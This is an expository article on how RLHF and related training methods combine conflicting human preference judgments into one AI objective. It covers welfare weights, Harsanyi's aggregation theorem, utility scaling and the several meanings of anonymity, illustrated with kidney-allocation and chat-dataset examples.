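# Combining Conflicting Human Preferences into One AI Objective: Anonymity, Welfare Weights and the Utilitarian Benchmark

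## From many people's comparisons to one trained objective

Preference aggregation, in AI alignment, is the task of turning many people's judgments into a single objective for an AI system. The task arises when developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of human writing, which contains bad advice as well as good. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which they ask people which of the model's answers they prefer and adjust the model towards those answers. People often disagree, but the result is a single model, so the training procedure must settle their disagreements somehow. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, provides tools for studying how it does so.

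### Collecting the comparisons

Most people can pick the better of two answers, but few could write down what makes an answer good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) gives this as the reason for learning from human judgments. A developer samples two or more responses to a prompt from a model, shows them to an annotator and records the choice.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a large public dataset built in this way. Annotators earned between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education, and chose one of four responses at each turn of a short conversation. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and it records which person made each choice. HH, an older dataset from the AI company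 Anthropic, holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but does not show which comparisons came from the same person.

Annotators can compare only the responses they are shown, so no rule for combining their preferences can recover a preference for a response that nobody saw. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model never produces the religious reply, no annotator can choose it. Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is common. On everyday prompts, a set of four independently sampled responses contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

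### Training on them

To learn from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how choices relate to what people value. The usual one is the logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model. Write u for the utility difference between A and B, that is, how much more a person values A than B, with a positive sign if they favour A. The person then picks A with probability

s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

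Someone who values the two equally picks A half the time. Someone with u = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and someone with u = 3 picks it 95% of the time. In this model, people choose less consistently when they care less about the difference.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the primary strategy of the leading AI companies for making language models more capable and controllable. It usually begins with fine-tuning on high-quality examples. Next the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the logistic model, which means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

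−log s( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

If 73 of every 100 labels on a pair of responses favour A, and nothing else constrains the two scores, A's score ends up one point higher than the other's, because s(1) = 0.73. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty, equal to β times a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original, keeps the language model from drifting towards kinds of responses that the reward model has no data on.

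Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution to the penalised problem, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Rearranging this equation gives r as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can replace r in the loss above with this expression and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

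Both methods take the same input, a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The triples do not identify who made each comparison. Pooled training fits one reward model or policy (a language model regarded as a rule for choosing responses) to everyone's comparisons together, ignoring who made each. Even when a dataset includes annotator identifiers, as Community Alignment does, the standard loss does not use them.

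### A utility for each person

Pooled training produces one reward for everybody. To ask what became of each person's preferences along the way, one has to give each person a utility function of their own. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a form that is standard in theoretical work on RLHF. They describe each response to each prompt by a list of features φ(x, y), the same list for everyone, and set person n's utility to

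u_n(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ_n,

the features times a personal parameter θ_n, added up. The parameter holds one number for each feature. On any comparison, the person's utility difference is the difference in features between A and B, times θ_n.

One of their datasets concerns kidney allocation. Respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and the features include the years of life a patient would gain and the years the patient has waited. Suppose patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B but has waited two years less. Two people who agree on every fact about the patients can still favour different ones. Someone who puts a weight of 0.2 on each year of life and 0.5 on each year of waiting gets a utility difference of 10 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = +1 and favours A. Someone whose weights are 0.1 and 1 gets 10 × 0.1 − 2 × 1 = −1 and favours B.

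The form is attractive to theorists because sums stay inside it. Let the welfare weights w_1, …, w_N be non-negative numbers that add up to one, where w_n is how much person n's utility counts in the social objective. The weighted sum of everyone's utilities is then φ(x, y) · (w_1θ_1 + … + w_Nθ_N), which is the utility of an imaginary person whose parameter is the weighted average. So one model of the same form can express any compromise of this kind, though it does not follow that training will find it. (Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the usual argument for looking at weighted sums in the first place.)

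If the features are the raw attributes, a linear model cannot represent value that tails off as an attribute grows, or value that depends on two attributes occurring together. Adding squares and products to the feature list fixes this but means estimating more numbers for each person. The model still omits any consideration that no feature captures. In much real training the features themselves also change, so Halpern and colleagues present the fixed-feature model as an analytically convenient special case. It corresponds to freezing a pretrained network and training only a last layer on top. The size of θ_n can be inferred from choices only relative to the person's own inconsistency, so someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly will look like someone who cares little.

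Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much the curvature matters in practice by fitting each person separately, with and without squared features, and predicting choices held back from the fit. On the kidney data, with about 480 comparisons per person, the squares raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1%. On data about food donations and trolley problems, with 45 and 69 comparisons per person, the squares made predictions worse. This is only weak evidence that people's values are linear, because any richer model will tend to overfit a few dozen data points. Even the linear fit did badly on the trolley problems. Its log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting a probability of one half. The linear form is probably best treated as a workable estimate when data are scarce, and theorems that assume it apply only as far as the chosen features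 capture what people value.

### Noise and disagreement

Pooled training would raise no question of fairness if everyone shared one reward function and their choices differed only by mistake. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume this, treating people's choices as noisy evidence of one true reward. Under that assumption, annotators are interchangeable, and more labels bring the fitted reward closer to the true one. The assumption is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a program runs, because the answer does not depend on who is asked. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should not assert a common misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it.

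Some of the variation in preference data is noise, so two conflicting labels are not enough to show that two people disagree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which annotators judged the same pairs of responses in two sessions. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. In the logistic model, if a person picks their favourite with probability p each time, independently, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, or a utility difference of about 1.4, though this treats all the pairs as equally close, which they surely were not. Respondents in the kidney study were more consistent and reversed themselves on only 6.9% of repeated questions.

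Annotators' slips average out, but much of the observed disagreement seems unlikely to. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for variation that obscures a true label, and "signal" for disagreement that arises because annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. An example from *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) is signal in this sense. The prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response answers no, the other calls the question open, and two annotators chose different responses. It is hard to see what true label a more careful annotator could have found.

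Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to express different values. In every country, a substantial share of people leaned towards each combination of traditional or secular values with values of security or self-expression. Each person answered only 20 prompts, so some of the variation must be due to chance. But chance would not make disagreement correlate with who the annotators are, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a dataset of safety judgments in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. In its own study of safety testing for mental-health uses of AI, disagreement followed the evaluators' normative frameworks instead, so recruiting a demographically balanced panel would not remove it.

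Not every disagreement is a clash of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets and traced most cases to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. Clearer instructions could presumably remove some of these disagreements. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a more useful distinction between random and systematic variation, whatever the source. A lasting preference for short answers is less weighty than a view about sentience, but it is systematic, and a model that gives everyone long answers overrides it.

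When people disagree systematically, there is no single true reward for the fitted model to recover. The fitted score for a response then depends on how many labels each person supplied and on the shape of the loss, and the fitting procedure is in effect a voting rule. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. Developers can avoid part of the problem by personalising the model, but only for responses that affect nobody except the reader. People who disagree about how to allocate kidneys, for example, still need a single allocation. Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles, still requires people to agree on the principles and on what to do when those principles conflict.

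### Three people and two options

Reasonable rules for combining preferences can lead to different choices, as a small example shows. One model must choose between A and B for three people, whose utility differences (A minus B) are −2, −2 and +5. In the linear form, a single feature produces these differences if A has one more unit of it than B and the three personal parameters are −2, −2 and 5.

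The first two people prefer B, so B wins a vote by two to one. The sum of the utility differences is −2 − 2 + 5 = +1, so total utility is higher under A. None of the three has made a mistake, and collecting more labels from them would not reduce their disagreement. The results differ because the sum takes into account how strongly each person prefers an option and the vote does not. The sum makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing for each person.

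A developer who knew the three numbers, and whose they were, could choose welfare weights and train towards the weighted sum. Pooled labels show only how many choices favoured A and how many favoured B. Which weighted sums of people's welfare can training aim at if the developer does not know, or may not use, who made each choice?

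## The utilitarian benchmark and what welfare weights mean

Before asking which weighted sums training can aim at, one needs a way to tell how much welfare a given model delivers and how much the best model would. In the linear form, the target is the weighted average of people's parameters,

θ_w = w_1θ_1 + … + w_Nθ_N.

α denotes the features of A minus the features of B. The weighted sum favours A whenever α · θ_w is positive. For the three people with utility differences of −2, −2 and +5, equal weights give +1/3, which favours A.

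### What a deployed model delivers

A model with parameter θ picks A with probability s(α · θ), so what a person gets from it is an average over its choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure this average against a baseline of flipping a fair coin on every question. Person n's welfare is

U_n(θ) = average of (α · θ_n) × ( s(α · θ) − ½ ),

taken over the questions the model will face in use. The first factor is how much the person wants A, and the second is how much more often than a coin the model chooses it. Someone with negative welfare would have done better with the coin.

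Suppose a model for the three people uses θ_w itself, which is 1/3 if A has one more unit of the single feature. It picks A with probability s(1/3), or 58% of the time. Welfare is then −0.17 for each of the first two people and +0.41 for the third, an average of about 0.03. A model that always picks A gives them −1, −1 and +2.5, an average of 0.17. The first model produces only about a sixth of the available welfare, even though its parameter is exactly right, because it picks A only as often as the imaginary average person would.

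Changing the baseline adds a constant to each person's welfare, so it does not affect which model is best, but it does affect the percentage of maximum welfare that a model achieves. If the baseline were a model that always chose B, the hesitant model would reach 58% of the maximum instead of 17%.

### Why the best model lies at a corner

Person n's parameter does not vary from question to question, so it can be taken outside the average. This leaves U_n(θ) = θ_n · ψ(θ), where

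ψ(θ) = average of α × ( s(α · θ) − ½ ).

The vector ψ is the model's impact. Each entry measures how much more of one feature the model's choices deliver than coin flips would. Two models with the same impact give every person the same welfare, however much their individual answers differ.

The two kidney respondents from the previous section show how this works. The first puts a weight of 0.2 on each year of life gained and 0.5 on each year of waiting, and the second puts 0.1 and 1. Suppose two kinds of case arise equally often. In both, patient A has waited two years less than patient B. In the first kind A would gain 12 more years of life, and in the second only 4 more. With equal weights, θ_w is (0.15, 0.75), which favours A by 0.3 in the first kind of case and B by 0.9 in the second. Four models always give the same answer to the same kind of case:

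| Choice in the first and second kind of case | Impact (years of life, years of waiting) | First respondent's welfare | Second respondent's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B, B | (−4, 1) | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| A, A | (4, −1) | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| B, A | (−2, 0) | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

A model that sometimes picks A and sometimes B has an impact somewhere between these four points, which are the corners of a parallelogram. With more questions and more features, the feasible set becomes a many-sided solid, still with straight edges. Because welfare is a linear function of impact, it always reaches its highest value on this set at a corner. For any single question, if the weighted sum is even slightly higher for A than for B, every increase in the probability of A adds welfare, so the best probability is 1. Mixing A and B lowers welfare unless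 the two are exactly tied.

The main theorem of Wojtowicz and colleagues is that a single θ can produce any impact inside the feasible set and come as close as one likes to any impact on its boundary. This is not obvious, because a model may face thousands of questions with only a handful of parameters, so it cannot set each probability separately. The proof treats ψ as the slope of a strictly convex function of θ, so two values of θ give the same impact only if they agree on every deployment question. How steeply that function rises for very large θ determines where the boundary lies.

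Multiplying θ_w by a growing number ν moves the model toward the best corner. The signs of α · θ_w stay the same while the model's choices become more decisive. In the limit, average welfare reaches the utilitarian benchmark, which is half the average absolute value of α · θ_w. At any finite ν, the model loses at most a fraction 2exp(−νm) of the benchmark, where m is the smallest non-zero absolute value of α · θ_w on any question. In the kidney example m is 0.3, so multiplying θ_w by 18 brings the model within 1% of the benchmark. Questions on which the weighted sum is nearly tied require a larger multiplier.

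Only the direction of θ_w therefore matters for the optimum. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) aims to recover the population's average parameter only up to a positive factor. This is enough even with the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model, since a developer can offset a change in the scale of the reward by changing the strength of the penalty. But the penalty also deliberately keeps a trained model away from the corner, so a model can fall short of the benchmark either by favouring the wrong option or by favouring the right one too weakly. The hesitant model above loses 83% of the available welfare without favouring the wrong option.

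### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

None of this explains why a developer should want a sum in the first place. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how people and society should rank lotteries, meaning outcomes drawn with known probabilities. A model that answers A 60% of the time offers a lottery in this sense. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

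1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function W of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. (Economists call this Pareto indifference.)

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities must have the same W, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the midpoint of its values under the two lotteries, and W is also the midpoint of its own two values, because all of them are expectations. The same averaging holds for any other mixture, so W must be a linear function of the individual utilities.

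The third premise thus makes society's ranking depend only on people's utilities, and because both individuals and society follow expected utility, this dependence takes the form of a weighted sum. Without the second premise, society could also follow rules such as maximising the lowest expected utility. Pareto indifference alone does not guarantee positive weights. It allows a one-person society to rank everything in the opposite order to its only member, which gives that person a weight of −1. Ruling this out requires the stronger condition that society never ranks A below B when everybody likes A at least as much as B.

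The first premise, that people's preferences satisfy expected utility, is false as a description of people. Expected utility requires that if someone prefers one lottery to another, they still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites experimental evidence that people systematically violate this requirement, most famously in the Allais paradox, where they favor certainty more than the rule allows. Training data record the choices people actually made, even if they would correct those choices on reflection.

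The violations matter because Pareto indifference no longer implies a weighted sum under a more general theory of preference that drops the premise. Brandl and Brandt recover a weighted sum by adding Kenneth Arrow's condition that society's ranking of some options depends only on how people rank those options. If people may rank the basic options in any order, only one rule that treats everyone alike remains. This rule adds up utilities of a kind, but it takes no account of how strongly people feel, because each person contributes just +1 or −1 to a comparison of two basic options. It therefore agrees with majority vote, and it selects B in the three-person example.

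Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney, so society is indifferent about which of them gets it. Under expected utility, society must also be indifferent between choosing a patient outright and tossing a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can answer that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over. This answer saves the premise only if the features include how the decision was made, which a list of patient attributes does not.

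The third premise is the most appealing, although people can accept a lottery for bad reasons. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a planner who knows a gamble will leave somebody badly off should not approve it merely because each person was willing to take the risk. Their argument has more force for allocating donor kidneys than for a model that makes thousands of small choices affecting the same people, whose gains and losses can even out.

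On balance, the theorem seems to give people who already accept expected utility as a standard for public decisions a good reason to sum utilities, but it gives others less reason to prefer sums to the alternatives.

### From some weights to equal weights

Harsanyi's three premises don't require equal weights. As Brandl and Brandt point out, the theorem concerns one set of preferences in isolation, so the weights may depend on what those preferences are. For example, a society that gives double weight to anyone who favours A meets all three premises.

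Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, remove some of this freedom with a condition on groups. If two separate groups both prefer one option to another, the merged group must prefer it too. Under some technical assumptions, each person then has the same weight in every group they join, and the weights are unique up to a common factor. One assumption is that people's parameters do not all lie on a line, so the result does not cover the single-feature example. One person's weight may still be larger than another's.

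Equal weights require an added anonymity condition, under which swapping two people's utility functions leaves the social ranking unchanged. This condition is reasonable only if the functions are in the same unit. If one person's utility were measured in metres and another's in feet, weighting the numbers equally would favour the person measured in feet.

Harsanyi also gave a second argument, which Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter that first appeared in 1991, calls the Impartial Observer Theorem. An observer chooses between social arrangements while imagining an equal chance of being each member of society. The observer's expected utility is then the plain average of the members' utilities, so the equal chances produce equal weights. The equal chance is a plausible moral assumption. The harder step is that the observer must compare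 being the first person under B with being the third person under A, which presupposes a common scale.

It may also be impossible to recover the weights from the objective. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data with 15 numbers. Because there are so many more people than features, a vast range of weightings produce the same θ_w. If a developer claims to have weighted everyone equally, strongly unequal weights might have produced the same objective, and no one could tell from the model's behaviour which weights were used.

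### Whether the sum measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that even if all the premises are granted, Harsanyi's theorem is not about welfare, and Weymark stated the objection formally. Harsanyi's utility functions represent preferences over lotteries. If a non-negative function ranks lotteries correctly by its expected value, then the square of that expected value also ranks them correctly. The preferences alone give no reason to treat the expected value, rather than its square, as the measure of how well off the person is.

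The difference between utility and well-being can change which option is best. Suppose well-being is the square of utility. Under X, two people have well-being of 9 and 0; under Y, both have 4. Total well-being is higher under X, by 9 to 8. But their utilities are 3 and 0 under X and 2 each under Y, so the sum of utilities is higher under Y, by 4 to 3. A society that follows Harsanyi's theorem picks Y, and someone who wants to maximise total well-being would call that a mistake.

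One reply, based on measurement theory, is that expected utility is more than one label among many because it captures how people trade the size of a gain against the chance of getting it. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later granted that Broome and Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he found their normative case insufficient. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, goes further, arguing that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning, so there was no independent quantity that Harsanyi's sum failed to measure.

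Greaves's reply is persuasive about the word, but it does not help a developer much. If ordinary talk about well-being does not settle which quantity to add up, somebody has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether X or Y ranks higher.

Harsanyi's theorem also may not apply to utilities from a logistic fit, because his utilities come from how people rank gambles and logistic utilities come from how often people pick one option over another. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The logistic model places B exactly halfway between A and C. On Harsanyi's scale, B is halfway only if the person is indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, which comparison datasets don't measure. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the theorem to support weighted sums, and Aouad and colleagues cite it to support the average. With fitted utilities, the theorem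 supports these methods only if the two scales agree.

### Stated preferences

Preferences can also depart from welfare for more ordinary reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among the ways people's choices stray from their own interests. Such errors push many people in the same direction, so averaging over more annotators does not remove them. If most people choose the more flattering of two answers, the benchmark will reward flattery, whether or not it benefits them.

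In some datasets, such as the kidney one, the people who express the preferences are not the people affected. A respondent's welfare in the formula is then how closely the system's decisions match that respondent's moral judgments, with strongly held judgments counting for more. The patients' interests count only to the extent that respondents care about them. This may be the right objective for a public policy, but it is closer to a weighted vote on moral questions than to Bentham's sum of happiness.

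The subject of the questions also matters. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking people to choose between patient A and patient B conflates means with ends. Someone might pick the patient who has waited longer because they value fairness, or because they expect the policy to reduce deaths on the waiting list, and that expectation could be wrong. The researchers instead asked participants to compare the overall results of an allocation system, with about 40 questions per person. Current US policy for allocating hearts achieves 0.66 of the best result possible with hindsight, according to the combined utility function they obtained, and their optimised policy achieves 0.95. Asking about outcomes removes one source of error, but the benchmark still measures what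 participants want from the system, not how patients fare.

Below, "welfare" has its technical meaning, agreement with a person's fitted utility. A model can therefore meet the benchmark and still serve people badly when their stated preferences are a poor guide to their interests.

### Choice noise as a unit

The problem of the common unit remains, because multiplying one person's utility by c and dividing their weight by c leaves the objective unchanged. In the example with three equally weighted people, expressing the third person's utility in units half the size changes it from 5 to 10, and halving that person's weight keeps the sum at +1/3. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are now 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The same objective can therefore be described as weighting everyone equally or as counting the third person half as much as the others, and neither description means anything until someone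 fixes the units.

The logistic model fixes the welfare weights without anybody choosing them, because it defines a utility difference of 1 as the difference at which a person picks their favourite 73% of the time. Let v_n be how strongly person n favours A on a scale that is comparable across people, if such a scale exists, and let b_n be how consistently they choose. They then pick A with probability s(b_n v_n), where s is the logistic function. The literature that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues survey calls b_n the "rationality parameter". At zero, a person chooses at random, and as b_n grows, the probability that they pick their favourite approaches 1. Comparisons reveal only the product b_n v_n, and asking the same questions again does not help, since the new answers depend on the same product.

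Weighting fitted utilities equally therefore means weighting people in proportion to b_n on the comparable scale. Two people may care equally about A, but if one picks it 73% of the time and the other 95%, the second counts three times as much. Someone who always picks A would have an infinite fitted utility difference. In practice a penalty on large parameters keeps the estimate finite, but its size then depends partly on how many questions the person answered.

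The best argument for this is that people choose more consistently when they care more, as the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested. Francis Edgeworth's older idea of the just perceivable increment, the smallest change in happiness that a person can notice, also supports it. Ng uses this idea in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparisons of utility between people. If one noticeable step counts the same for everyone, people's ability to notice differences gives us a unit, and choice noise looks like a way to measure it.

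The analogy is weaker than it looks because Edgeworth's increments are changes in a person's own happiness, whereas an annotator may hesitate between two long answers because they are tired or reading in a second language. The kidney respondents' reversal rate of 6.9% corresponds to a typical utility difference of about 3.3, compared with about 1.4 for the chat responses in the repeat test (again treating all questions as equally close). People may care more than twice as much about the kidney questions, or those questions may be easier to answer the same way twice because each described the patients by five attributes.

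Choice noise is a tolerable unit for comparing one person's preferences across similar questions. When it is used to compare different people, those who answer with more care and stamina get more weight, as do those with stronger convictions. It seems hard to justify giving someone a larger say in how organs are allocated because they concentrated better. Pooled training partly counteracts this effect. Aouad and colleagues show that, when feature differences are normally distributed, pooled training gives less weight to the parameters of people who choose consistently, whether their consistency comes from concentration or conviction.

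### Putting everyone on the same scale

The alternative is to rescale each person's utility before adding. One method scales every θ_n to the same length. Another sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Adding utilities on this second scale is called relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens derived from a set of axioms in 1999.

With only two options, both methods erase intensity. The three people's differences of −2, −2 and +5 become −1, −1 and +1, so the average is −1/3 and B wins instead of A. In the original units, this amounts to welfare weights of 5/12, 5/12 and 2/12. Whether the reversal corrects an error depends on why the third person's number was 5. Rescaling removes an unfair advantage if they just answered more carefully than the others, but it discards the most important fact in the case if A would spare them a great deal of suffering.

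Rescaling is less drastic when it covers many questions at once. Each person then has a fixed total influence but can still care more about some questions than others. But someone who is nearly indifferent to everything the model does still gets as much influence as someone whose life depends on it.

The methods also disagree with one another. Zilberstein and colleagues use two scalings for the weights a person puts on different outcomes, making them either add up to one or form a vector of length one. For a single person the choice is immaterial, because both give the same ranking. For a sum across people it is not. The two kidney respondents, taken separately, would accept 2.5 and 10 years of life gained as compensation for one year less of waiting. Their combined rate depends on the scaling:

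| Scaling applied to each respondent before adding | Years of life equal in value to one year of waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| Weights add up to one | 4.3 |
| Equal length, waiting recorded in years | 4.1 |
| Equal length, waiting recorded in months | 5.8 |
| Zero to one, life gains differ by up to 20 years | 4.5 |
| Zero to one, life gains differ by up to 40 years | 4.9 |

(The last two rows assume that waiting times differ by up to 10 years and that every combination of the two attributes occurs.)

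If patient A would gain 4.7 more years of life than patient B, but B has waited one year longer, some of these scalings give the kidney to A and others to B. Scaling to equal length is hard to defend here, because recording waiting time in months instead of years should not affect who gets a transplant. Scaling from zero to one avoids this problem, since a person's best and worst options are the same in any unit, but its result depends on which options are on the list. When patients who stand to gain up to 40 years join the pool, a year of waiting becomes worth 4.9 years of life instead of 4.5, although neither respondent's preferences have changed.

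## Three things that "anonymous" can mean

In Harsanyi's framework, equal weights follow only from an added anonymity condition. Researchers also describe pooled training as anonymous, because it ignores who made each comparison. It would be natural to conclude that pooled training counts everyone equally, but often it does not, because the word means something different in each case. The literature uses it for at least three conditions:

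- An anonymous rule gives the same result when people swap their preferences or ballots.
- Anonymous data carry no link between labels that came from the same person.
- Equal label weights hold when every person supplies the same share of the labels on every comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues call a parameter "anonymously mix-recoverable" if pooled labels in these equal shares match its choice probabilities on every comparison.

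A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another:

| Method | Anonymous rule? | Works with anonymous data? | Equal label weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight utilitarianism | Yes | Not in general | Pooled training may need unequal ones |
| Majority vote on each comparison | Yes | Yes, if everyone labels each comparison once | Yes |
| Majority vote with extra votes for experts | No | Yes, if experts' labels carry a mark | No |
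| Pooled training where one person gives ten times as many labels as anyone else | No | Yes | No |
| A separate fit for each pseudonym, then an equal-weight sum | Yes | No | Not required |

### The axiom on rules

Brandl and Brandt write the axiom as f(R) = f(R^π), where f is the rule, R is the list of everyone's preferences, and π is any reassignment of those preferences among the same people. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) links the axiom to "one person, one vote".

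The three people have utility differences of −2, −2 and +5. With equal weights of 1/3, the weighted sum is +1/3, so A wins whichever of them holds the 5. If the first person instead has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the sum is −0.25 and B wins. If the first and third people then swap preferences, the sum becomes +1.5 and A wins, although the group holds the same opinions as before.

Any unequal weights fail in the same way. Suppose one person has a larger weight than another. If the first gets one more unit of utility from A than from B, the second gets one less, and everybody else is indifferent, then A wins. If the two people swap utilities, B wins. So among welfare weights that a developer fixes in advance, the axiom allows only equal ones.

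Anonymity has a similar effect on other kinds of rule. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* studies rules that take an interval from each person and return a single interval. A strategyproof rule of this kind, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, can have a separate built-in interval for every possible group of people, or 1,024 intervals for ten people. Under anonymity only the size of the group matters, so ten people need just 11 intervals, one for each size from zero to ten.

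### Majorities and dictators

The best-known use of the axiom is a theorem about votes between two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered ballots that favour A, favour B or express indifference, and rules that always return A, B or a tie. Simple majority is the only such rule with three properties:

1. Anonymity.
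2. Neutrality, which means that if everyone exchanges A and B on their ballots, the result is exchanged too.
3. Positive responsiveness, which means that if A is winning or tied and one person moves towards A, then A wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which implies that only the numbers of ballots for A and for B can matter. If these are equal, exchanging A and B leaves the numbers unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness then implies that A wins if it leads by one ballot or more.

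May's theorem covers ballots that don't record how strongly people feel, so it does not count against the sum of utilities, which picks A in the three-person example where the majority picks B. When people can report intensities, the equal-weight sum also has all three properties. People who disagree about whether to count votes or add utilities can therefore agree about anonymity.

With three or more options the axiom settles even less. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three standard rules, all of them anonymous and neutral, pick three different winners:

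- Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at the majorities between pairs. They form a cycle here, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A's over B, and B wins.

Anonymity, which requires equal treatment of people, is easy to confuse with neutrality, which requires equal treatment of options. A committee that keeps its current policy unless two thirds vote for a change treats its members alike but favours the current policy. A committee whose chair breaks ties treats the options alike but gives the chair more power than the other members. The usual penalty on drifting from the starting model breaks neutrality but not anonymity, because it favours responses that the starting model was already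 likely to give, no matter who prefers them.

Anonymity is also stronger than Arrow's condition of non-dictatorship, which requires only that no single person's preferences always prevail. Suppose a doctor's vote counts three times and four other people have one vote each. The doctor is not a dictator, because the others can win by four votes to three. But the rule is not anonymous, because swapping ballots can change the result. If the doctor and one other person favour A, A wins by four to three, but if the doctor swaps ballots with a supporter of B, B wins by five to two. Under Arrow's theorem, only dictatorships can meet his other conditions, and no dictatorship is anonymous, so no anonymous rule can meet those conditions. His theorem applies to rankings, and a developer who has comparable utilities can still add them up.

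Unequal voting weights do not always violate the anonymity axiom. If three people's votes count 3, 2 and 2, and everybody votes, any two of them outvote the third, so the result is the same as under ordinary majority rule. Unequal weights in a sum of utilities always violate it, because even a small difference in weights changes the result when the intensities of people's preferences are closely enough balanced.

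### Weights that follow the preferences

The axiom forbids weights that stay with a person whatever that person prefers, but allows weights that depend on the preferences themselves. A rule that doubles the weight of anyone who favours A is anonymous, because after a swap the double weight goes to whoever favours A now. (It is not neutral.)

Rescaling utilities works the same way. In the three-person example, zero-to-one scaling lowers the weight of whoever has the +5. Fitted utilities give consistent choosers extra influence, and this also passes the test because the fit treats consistency as part of a person's preferences. The axiom therefore cannot settle the dispute about scales, and an objection to giving consistent annotators more influence needs a different argument.

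In another example, Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise weighted welfare subject to a floor below which nobody may fall. They prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor has extra weight. Always choosing A gives the three people welfare of −1, −1 and +2.5. If the developer sets a floor of −0.5 for everyone, the best model picks A 75% of the time, which gives −0.5, −0.5 and +1.25. The first two people's weights rise from 1/3 to 5/12 each, while the third person's stays at 1/3. With these weights A and B are exactly tied, which is why a mixture can be optimal. The rule is anonymous as long as the starting weights and the floor are the same for everyone, because the extra weight goes to whoever would otherwise fall below the floor.

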